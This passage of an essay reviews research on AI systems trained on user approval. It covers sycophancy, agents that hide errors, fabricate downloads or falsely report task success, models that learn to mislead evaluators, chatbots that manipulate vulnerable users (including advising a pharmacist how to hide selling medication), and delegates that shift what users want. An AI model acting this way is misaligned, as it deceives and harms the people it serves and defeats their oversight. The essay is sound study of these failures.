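The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. In the December conversations, some users who had adopted such beliefs went on to end relationships, send confrontational messages or cancel subscriptions, and most still held the belief. Users seem to give low ratings when they notice the harm but can still give high ones otherwise, as with the tenant who never learns her landlord's lowest price.

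Users' high ratings of disempowering answers do not necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers, then used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Picking from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. Users appeared to prefer these answers, but the preference model neither favored nor reliably penalized them.

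### When agreement is support

Sometimes a person needs to hear that she did nothing wrong. Someone whose partner blames her for everything may ask an assistant whether a quarrel was her fault, and the truthful answer may be that it was not. Criticism can also be harmful or ineffective. Sharma and colleagues think that immediate safety and support should come before concerns about empowerment for users in an acute crisis. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it, and note that users complain about cold assistants as well as flattering ones.

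Anderson and colleagues distinguish empathic support from endorsement. An assistant can acknowledge that a user is hurt without accepting her account of who is to blame. They argue that training on immediate preferences teaches models to confuse the two, and that the consequences can be serious when a user is losing touch with reality. Relatives of people in AI-fueled delusional spirals have described users treating ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence that the assistant believed them.

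The experiment that varied tone suggests that an adviser can offer support without endorsement. A warm tone made no significant difference to how much a verdict changed participants' conviction or their willingness to apologize, but it seemed to reduce how much agreement raised their ratings. In Cheng and colleagues' preprint, agreement raised the rated quality of a neutral reply by an estimated 0.64 points, but of a warm reply by only about 0.22. For the likelihood of returning, the advantage fell from 0.83 to about 0.26, and for trust in the adviser's integrity it disappeared. Only the integrity result remained statistically significant in the published article after correction for multiple tests, so the other two are only suggestive. If they hold up, a delegate that criticizes its principal warmly would lose much less approval than one that does so in a neutral tone.

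Researchers could test whether a model is supporting people or flattering them by giving it each party's account of the same quarrel separately. A flattering model would side with whichever party was asking, while a model that supported people on the merits would reach about the same verdict both times. A better experiment would add a condition in which independent judges heard both sides and gave the verdict. The researchers could then ask both parties, some weeks later, how things had turned out.

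Anderson and colleagues recommend delayed measures of this kind, including regret, progress toward the user's goals and the accuracy of her beliefs. They cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took personal advice from assistants but were no better off for it. Measuring regret alone would not be enough, because most of the users who had adopted false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study expressed no regret. Someone would have to check these users' beliefs against the facts.

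## Feedback from principals who cannot see the results

People like agreement, so a delegate can win approval by agreeing with its principal. It can also win approval by making its work look better than it is, since a principal can only rate what she sees. Economists studied this problem in firms long before anyone trained a language model on ratings.

### The yes-men model

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considered firms that evaluate workers subjectively, and found that this gives a worker an incentive to conform to his supervisor's opinion. According to the summary in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, the basic model goes like this:

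1. A boss needs to estimate a number, X, such as the best value for a design parameter.
2. An employee can work to get his own estimate of X, called S. The harder he works, the more accurate S is.
3. The boss has a less accurate estimate, B.
4. The boss wants the employee to work hard, but nobody will ever know more about X than S and B. She therefore has to reward him for how close his report comes to B.

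This would do little harm if the employee knew nothing about B. His best guess at B would then be his best guess at X, so he would report that guess honestly, and working harder would bring his report closer to B on average. But he usually has some idea of what the boss thinks.

Suppose the tenant asks her delegate for the lowest rent her landlord would accept, which she will never learn. She rates the answer by how close it comes to her own estimate, which is typically off by 40. The delegate's research is typically off by 30 and points to 1,150. From her remarks, the delegate infers that she believes the figure is 1,250, and such inferences about her opinion are typically off by 50. ("Typically" means one standard deviation here, and the errors are independent.)

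The research differs from the tenant's estimate by 50 on average, which is the square root of 30² + 40². The estimate inferred from her remarks also differs from hers by 50 on average. The two are equally good guides to her opinion, so the answer that will come closest to it is halfway between them, at 1,200. An honest delegate would also move a little toward her estimate, because her opinion is some evidence about the landlord. But her remarks are a much worse guide to the landlord than the research is, so the honest answer would be about 1,168.

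The remarks also weaken the delegate's incentive to research carefully. Suppose careless research is typically off by 70. If the delegate knew nothing of her opinion, careful work would cut the typical gap between its answer and her estimate from 81 to 50. Once it has heard her remarks, careful work cuts the gap only from 42 to 35.

Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to keep their workers honest by giving up incentive pay. For the tenant, this would mean not training the delegate on her ratings of such answers. That would remove both the pressure to conform and the pressure to find out the price.

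Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honesty. In the lease example, the tenant might do this by asking for the delegate's finding and its guess at her opinion separately, averaging the two herself, and rating the average. The delegate would then gain nothing by shading its finding. But she would need to know how accurate each source was, and a thumbs-up button doesn't collect that information.

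Competition between delegates may not help either. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, show that competing employees can become yes men whose investment decisions agree too much with preconceived notions. This matters for Greenblatt's hope that many sellers would compete over how well their delegates are aligned. An adviser can also give bad advice without any pressure to match an existing opinion. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an adviser who wants what the principal wants, except that he ignores how much she might benefit from rejecting every project. He favors projects that look better, sometimes even when another project would be better for both of them.

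### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalized the problem for AI systems. A ChatGPT user can rate an answer without seeing the web pages it came from, but earlier analyses of training on human comparisons had assumed that the evaluator sees everything.

In their model, the evaluator sees only some observations, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what probably happened and works out how good that would be on average. Her choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with this expected value in place of the true one. The training algorithm treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it learns how good each course of events looks to her. An agent trained on the result maximizes apparent value, which is related to true value by

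apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

Overestimation is the amount by which events look better than they are, and underestimation the amount by which they look worse, each averaged over what the agent might bring about. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing an agent with the best possible one:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent increases overestimation, and its apparent value is higher.
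- Overjustification: the agent reduces underestimation, but its true value is lower. It gives up real performance to make a good impression, like a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

The paper proves that if the agent that looks best is not the best, and the best agent does not look equally good, the one that looks best must have at least one of these faults. Its apparent value is higher than the best agent's and its true value is lower, so the gap between the two values is larger. By the equation, a larger gap requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also covers methods that learn directly from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

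### The hidden error message

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. The user sees only a log. For her, the driver has a value of 1, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the user dislikes the suppression.

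If the log mentions only the driver, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth −5. A trusting user who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding it makes the outcome look 2 points better to her. A suspicious user who thinks a hidden failure 90% likely values the same log at −4.4. The table gives the average value of each choice for a trusting user when CUDA installs half the time, and for a suspicious user when it installs one time in ten.

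| What the agent does | True value, 50% success | As it looks to the trusting user | True value, 10% success | As it looks to the suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting user, the agent learns to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. Honest logging looks better to her only if she thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely. With the suspicious user, the best choice is to stop after installing the driver, but she would take this for a cover-up, so the agent attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten and shows her the failure. This behavior, called overjustification, leaves her 3.5 points worse off. Lang and colleagues also trained agents in simulation on the choices of a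 synthetic user, and both behaviors appeared.

An obvious remedy is to tell the training algorithm what the user can and cannot see. This led to the best choice in three of the four cases that Lang and colleagues simulated, though they attributed the success with the suspicious user to luck. It failed with the trusting user. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the user's choices never reveal how much she values one outcome over the other. The algorithm can wrongly infer that success with errors suppressed is especially valuable, and further comparisons will not correct the mistake.

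The problem is probably worse for a delegate than in this model. Lang and colleagues assume that what the user sees depends only on what happened. They mention, as a more speculative case, a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing. A delegate that writes its own reports is close to that case.

### Approval without correctness

Lang and colleagues used synthetic users, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real people on two tasks whose correct answers were known. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program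 and write their own tests. In both tasks, people earned more for correct judgments, which gave them a reason to look for mistakes.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one using a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena and the other using a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments. The table compares evaluators' judgments, in percent, before and after this training. The bottom row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

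| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judgments that were mistaken | 40.8 → 48.2 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 46.7 → 70.2 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators hadn't become careless.

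The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself while defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier model's version passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but often failed the student's first test. The trained model's version passed 26.8% of the full set but all of the student's tests.

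Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answer was correct. Correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which supports the view that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The study is now two years old, and its models, at about 7 billion parameters, were small even then. Its evaluators might also have caught more errors with more time. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available instead of using human ratings, because they had noticed that students wrote only two or three simple tests per program. This reward agreed with the students' judgments almost as well as the students agreed with each other, but it may have been easier to exploit. The reading result with Chatbot Arena votes is the closest to commercial practice.

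### Agents that report on their own tasks

Since then, researchers have turned to agents that carry out tasks over many steps and then report on them. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports tests of 11 widely used agents on 200 tasks that involved reading, writing or searching for files under constraints. All 11 agents sometimes concealed failures, although nobody had asked them to lie. When an agent could not download a file, for example, it sometimes made up the contents, saved them and told the user that the task had succeeded.

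*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives figures for larger models and a more realistic setting, customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies. Over 9,876 runs, the researchers compared the claims of agents from eight families of frontier models with the actual state of the system. Where only the agent could act on the system, agents falsely claimed success in 44 to 52% of failures. Where a simulated user could check the system, the share was 3%. This difference is consistent with false claims depending on what the other party can see, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The figures are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a user receives a false report.

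Replacing the principal with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. On another set of tasks, in personal apps, the best judge separated true from false claims with a score of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges took long, complicated sequences of actions as signs of success, even when the agent had read data but changed nothing. In customer service, confident wording misled them. A developer who rewarded agents based on these verdicts would be rewarding them for appearing to succeed, much as a hurried human would.

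*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) shows how much a report can depend on circumstances unrelated to its truth. In one test, the researchers took away a tool that an agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployed models, even though the step was still unfinished.

These results extend the concern from answers that people check to work they never see, and to far more capable models than Wen and colleagues used. But they are weaker evidence that approval is the cause. An agent could learn to announce success by imitating records of completed tasks. Yang and colleagues similarly found that much sycophancy was present before preference training. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to compare the same agent's reports before and after training on ratings, as Wen and colleagues did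 with answers.

### Error, omission and deception

A report can mislead a principal because the delegate is mistaken, leaves something out, or benefits from misleading her. The false reports of completion in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* could be honest errors, if the agents assumed that a task was finished when they had nothing left to do. The fabricated download is much harder to explain as an error. Lang and colleagues count a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require conscious intention, so a habit that training has reinforced can count.

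Developers may also find deception harder to detect when they did not intend to train it into a model. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that uses a model's internal activity. It detected flawed programs almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models.

A principal's feedback alone can correct honest errors that she notices, such as a shopping agent's purchase of the wrong size, but it does not correct the errors she misses and may make things worse. After training, Wen and colleagues' programming model made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for, but its programs were about as likely to be wrong as before, and the remaining errors were the ones that people missed.

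Selective reporting is harder to correct, because every report leaves things out and many omissions are harmless. If the delegate doesn't tell the tenant that the landlord hinted at 1,150, she doesn't know there is an omission to penalize. She could penalize every short report, but then her delegate, like the suspicious user's agent, would waste effort proving that it has nothing to hide.

When an agent deceives its principal, feedback based only on the agent's report rewards the deception, so the principal needs another way to find out what happened. In the installation example, suppose the trusting user sometimes inspects the computer when the log doesn't mention CUDA. A hidden failure scores −2 if she doesn't look and −5 if she does, while an honest failure scores −4. She would have to inspect the computer in more than two thirds of these cases for honesty to score higher on average. If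 she instead gave −24 to a hidden failure she discovered, inspecting in one case out of ten would be enough.

This works because she can inspect the state of the computer. Waiting to rate the delegate until the consequences are known likewise works only if they become visible. The tenant would have to ask her landlord what he would have accepted, and he has good reason not to tell her.

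## Delegates that change what their principals want

A principal who inspects her delegate's work can catch it hiding a bad result. Inspection doesn't help if the delegate has changed what she wants, because she may then see everything it did and still approve. The tenant is in this position if her delegate has taught her to value a quick, friendly settlement over a low rent.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this problem. The model builds on the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of situations, a set of actions, the chances that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that assigns a reward to each step. The reward function normally stays the same. This suits chess, where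 the value of a win doesn't change during the game, but a person's wants can change while a delegate is serving her.

### Wants as part of the state

In the new model, the state has two parts: the outside situation, s, and the principal's state of mind, θ. When the delegate takes action a, both can change. The chance of each combination is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where s′ and θ′ are the next situation and the next state of mind. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores a step as the principal would score it in that state of mind. The same step can therefore have several scores. Hard bargaining might score well by the wants the tenant has in January and badly by the ones she has in June. The model itself does not determine which score counts, so a designer has to add a rule.

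θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, since all of them affect how people rate things. A delegate that corrects the tenant's mistake about local rents might therefore change θ without changing her tastes. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in what someone wants, but they doubt that developers can fully separate the two when they learn from ratings.

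To define influence, they compare the delegate with one that does nothing. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, influences the principal if

P(course of her wants | policy) ≠ P(course of her wants | doing nothing).

A scoring method creates an *incentive to influence* if and only if every policy that scores best under it changes what the principal wants. Side effects count, so the delegate need not intend the change.

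### Three renewals

Suppose the tenant will renew her lease three times, and at first she wants a low rent. Her delegate could bargain hard each time, which scores 1 per renewal by her original want. Or it could use the first renewal, which would then score 0, to persuade her that a quick, friendly settlement matters more than the rent. The next two renewals would score 3 each by her new want, because the landlord is always happy to settle quickly at a high rent. Quick settlements score 0 by her original want, as does hard bargaining by her new one.

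| Plan | Score by her original want | Score by her new want |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Persuade | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 |

If each renewal is scored by what she wants at the time, bargaining totals 3 and persuading totals 6, so the delegate persuades her. The totals are the same if she scores all three renewals at the end, because she keeps her original want under bargaining and has the new one under persuading. If she would have kept her original want without the delegate, both ways of scoring give the delegate an incentive to influence her. If every renewal is scored by her original want, bargaining totals 3 and persuading totals 0.

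Adding up these points assumes that a point measured by what she wants now is worth as much as one measured by what she wanted before. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can compare a person's satisfaction across changes like this. A training process that adds up ratings still makes the comparison, because it counts every 9 equally, whatever she wanted when she gave it.

Judging by the original want protects the tenant here, but it also rules out changes that a person would welcome. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even on future evenings when she will be too tired to want them. With the tenant's numbers, leaving Diana alone for three evenings scores 3 by her original want, while getting her to exercise on the first evening scores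 0 by that want and 6 by the new one. A trainer that always judged by her original want would leave her alone, although she might later be very glad of the change.

Such a rule can also hold a person to a want she has given up on her own. If the tenant stopped liking haggling after a year, a delegate that judged by her original want would go on haggling. If she could order it to stop, it would have a reason to talk her back into her old view before she did. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of entrenchment "reward lock-in". Asking people again from time to time what they want may not solve it, because a person whom the system has kept in one state of mind may repeat the wants that go with it.

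Their other main example seems to call for the opposite answer to Diana's. Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Many people would side with the energetic Diana and with the original Bob. But the two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, so no rule based only on these can give both answers. To tell the cases apart, a designer needs some view about which changes in a person's wants are legitimate.

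### How far ahead the delegate looks

With only one renewal left, the tenant's delegate would bargain, because persuading would score 0 and bargaining 1. With two left, persuading would already score higher, 3 to 2. This suggests making delegates short-sighted, so that they never gain by changing what someone wants.

A principal's strong resistance does not protect her if the delegate plans far enough ahead. Suppose the tenant hated being persuaded so much that the first renewal scored −20 by her original want. Over three renewals, persuading her would score −14, compared with 3 for not persuading her. Over 12 renewals, it would score 13, compared with 12. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for simple cases with two possible sets of wants, where the change is certain and permanent. If the average score per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a delegate that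 adds up scores as they come will change the person's wants, given a long enough plan, because the loss from making the change happens once and the gain comes at every later step.

However, short-sightedness can also cause harm. A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a user sees, may get more clicks today by showing a misleading headline. The user then loses trust in the system and clicks less, but a system that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for that. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A short-sighted delegate would also be worse at anything that takes patience, such as turning down this month's flat to get a better one next month.

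### Eight notions of alignment

Even if no horizon is safe, a better scoring rule might be. Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules, and the table applies them to the tenant. The table assumes that bargaining and persuading are the only plans and that she would keep her original want without the delegate.

| Notion | Wants that score each renewal | Plan selected |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that renewal | Persuade |
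| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Persuade |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Bargain |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had by then without the delegate | Bargain |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the designer |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that renewal, but the delegate must not alter their course | Bargain |
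| Myopic reward | Those she has at that renewal, with no thought for later ones | Bargain |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Either |

Under both real-time and final reward, a delegate can score higher by changing what its principal wants. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble the real-time version, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. For Bob, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 by his original wants and each later one scores 100 by his new ones, so a real-time system converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Final reward is worse because Bob's converted self also scores the first step, so converting him is rewarded even in a one-step plan. Carroll and colleagues think that standard preference training resembles final reward. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can earn a high rating by swaying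 the rater.

Updating the delegate's estimate of what its principal wants more often does not remove this incentive. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalized assistants treat the user's currently inferred preferences as a fixed target. If the tenant's delegate inferred her preferences again before each renewal, it would find after the first renewal that she wanted quick settlements, and would pursue them without checking what had caused that preference.

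Initial, natural shifts and privileged reward all score the delegate by wants that it cannot alter. This risks lock-in, among other dangers. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An assistant scored by his initial wants would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was. It would change his wants even though its score ignored the change. Natural shifts reward has the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone. It also does not reward the assistant for helping people improve their wants beyond what they would have managed on their own. With privileged reward, a designer could choose the wants that Derek would have if he were fully informed and had thought everything through. Somebody would still have to decide what those were, which is hard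 to do for a system that advises people on every part of their lives.

Constrained real-time reward forbids all influence, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing. A delegate under this rule could hardly act as a teacher or a therapist, since their work partly involves changing how people see things. Myopic reward is vulnerable to the clickbait problem.

ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability"), Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows a delegate to influence its principal only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wants the principal could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the delegate must choose one that no other passing policy beats by one set of wants without doing worse by another. For the tenant, doing nothing scores 0 by both wants, so both plans pass and the rule does not choose between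 them. If she resented the persuasion even slightly, so that the first renewal scored −1 by her original want, only bargaining would pass. In practice, sets of wants often conflict so much that only doing nothing passes. The rule protects Bob from conspiracy theories, but it also leaves Diana on the couch.

Carroll and colleagues offer their tiny examples only as proof that each notion can fail. The examples don't show how often a real delegate would fail under any of them. The model also assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, which is doubtful for an assistant that someone has asked a question. And it can't directly represent what a person thinks about having her wants changed, which seems to matter a lot, since someone who asks for help to stop smoking is inviting such a change.

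Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to choose between being very cautious and making difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable. They remain fairly hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws a similar lesson from their model, arguing that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that developers should govern it in systems people actually use.

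### From recommender systems to chatbots

Researchers first studied these incentives in recommender systems. In 2020 Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping such systems short-sighted so they would not learn to change their users. In 2022 Carroll and others estimated how a recommender would shift the preferences of simulated users, and in 2023 Kasirzadeh and Evans described similar "user tampering". A recommender can influence someone only through the items it selects, but a chatbot can also argue with her, and a personal delegate has a good deal of information about her.

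*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalized systems could gradually shift users toward wants that are commercially or politically valuable to someone else. It calls this "preference laundering", because the system would appear to serve the user's own wishes. The paper does not test this possibility with an experiment.

### Training a model on users' thumbs

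Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when its users' ratings are the reward. OpenAI added such ratings to GPT-4o's training the following year. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that initially behaved well in nearly all of their tests. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version.

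There were four settings:

- Therapy talk: a user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drinking, and rates the chatbot highly if it supports her.
- Booking: a user wants a flight or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that she cannot see.
- Advice about an action: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tries it, she enjoys it at first and rates the rest of the conversation more highly.
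- Politics: a user asks a question that reveals her opinion.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her how to keep anyone from noticing. In the booking setting, it claimed failed bookings had succeeded. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

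The booking setting also produced something closer to a preference shift. When a booking failed, the chatbot sometimes cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants to go has no reason to complain about not having a ticket. The advice setting resembles the tenant's three renewals, because the chatbot's first reply steered the user toward an act that would make her rate later replies more highly. It did this partly by leaving out the act's bad consequences.

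### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with both vulnerable and non-vulnerable users. Only the vulnerable users rated harmful encouragement highly, and the chatbot saw background notes that described them as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

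To see why so small a share is enough, suppose that encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 3 points and lowers everyone else's by 3. A chatbot that can't tell its users apart would gain from encouraging all of them only if more than half were vulnerable. One that can tell them apart can encourage only the vulnerable users and gain 3 points from each, however few there are.

The chatbot could also identify vulnerable users when the notes did not mention gullibility. In another test, the only difference between the two groups was that vulnerable users liked red and the rest liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use the color. In a third, all users opened with the same message, so the chatbot had to find out during the conversation which users were vulnerable. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Half of the users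 in these further tests were vulnerable, so the tests do not show whether such weak clues would be enough if vulnerable users were rare.

This is a particular concern for personal delegates. A model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A delegate needs information about its principal's habits and weaknesses to serve her, and it could use the same information to win her approval without serving her.

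### Tests and safeguards

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests one. The other checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user says she likes it or wrote it. Training on user feedback often did not change the scores, even when all of the simulated users were vulnerable. When 2% were vulnerable, the scores in the therapy setting matched the original model's. The chatbot had learned to respond to signs that a particular kind of person was asking for a particular kind of support, and quiz questions do not contain those signs.

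The first safeguard was to mix ordinary safety training data into each round. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy talk. But it improved the model's scores on the published tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model safer than it was.

The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, the researchers gave the filter access to the failed bookings and instructed it to treat hiding an error from the user as a form of deception. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but more often tried to talk users out of making them. The filter had trouble recognizing this as harmful, and a user would too, because a friend might say the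 same thing about the weather.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They had not trained it on written reasoning, so it had apparently generalized from its training on replies. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

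### What simulated users leave unproved

None of the users were real, so the study does not show how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues think a small minority plausibly would, and the 2% result suggests that a small minority could be enough. Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations makes this more credible. But Williams and colleagues built some of the incentives into their simulation. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. In three of the settings, the model that rated the replies was also the one they were training, so the chatbot might have learned to exploit that model's quirks as a rater and not only weaknesses that people share.

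The simulated users also had no lives outside the conversation, so they could not show a lasting change in what they wanted. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behavior "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in preferences or values. Their chatbots mostly learned to exploit weaknesses that the users already had.

The experiments also did not show a model working toward a distant reward, since the conversations had only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the models did not become much more harmful than with short conversations. The same behaviors emerged in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are still small by current standards. A real trial would require developers to keep training a chatbot on vulnerable people's ratings, which would be expensive and hard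 to justify ethically.

### How persuasive current systems are

A delegate with an incentive to change what its principal wants may not be able to. The best evidence on this ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. They were not told which they had talked to. The systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

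Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

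The AI systems probably did better because they provided more information faster. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People who heard inaccurate claims were also just as likely to feel that they had learned a lot. Participants in the donation experiment found the AI system more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so a delegate can change its principal's mind without losing its principal's approval.

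The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, so the experiments measure what the systems can do when told to, not whether training on approval makes a system try. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures "efficacy", the effect of manipulation on people's beliefs and behavior, separately from "propensity", whether a model manipulates at all. A very persuasive delegate could be harmless if it had no incentive to change its principal, and a delegate with a strong incentive could still be too clumsy to succeed.

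Most of the change in opinion also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

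These were single conversations with a stranger, with a median length of 14 minutes in the policy experiments. A delegate could return to the same subject every week, before the effect of the last conversation had worn off, and its principal might trust it more than she would a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. Opinions about national policy may also be easier or harder to change than what someone wants for her own life.

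An experiment on preference shift would need to follow three groups of people for months: one with a delegate trained on their ratings, one with the same delegate without that training, and one with no delegate. Researchers would record what everyone wanted at the start and at the end. The group with no delegate would show how people's wants change on their own, which is the baseline that Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence requires. Comparing the other two groups would show how much of any further change came from training on approval.

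## How an approval-directed agent works

A delegate trained on ratings can gain by hiding things from its principal or by changing what she wants, because she rates it after it has acted. An approval-directed agent also relies on its overseer's approval, but it predicts that approval before it acts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the design in 2014, in an essay republished as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He suggested it as an alternative to building machines that pursue goals, at a time when researchers worried about powerful machines were mostly asking how to give them goals that people would agree with.

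### The procedure

To choose an act, the agent goes through three steps:

1. It lists the acts available to it.
2. For each act, it estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that the overseer would give if she considered the act at length.
3. It takes the act with the highest expected rating.

The overseer should rate one act above another if she expects it to have better consequences. The agent can therefore do things that help only much later, such as turning down a flat this month, as long as she would see why they help.

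Most of the time the overseer doesn't rate anything. The agent predicts how she would rate its actions, so one person can oversee many agents and spend her time on something else. The imagined overseer can also have assistants, powerful computers and hours to consider a decision that the agent makes in a second.

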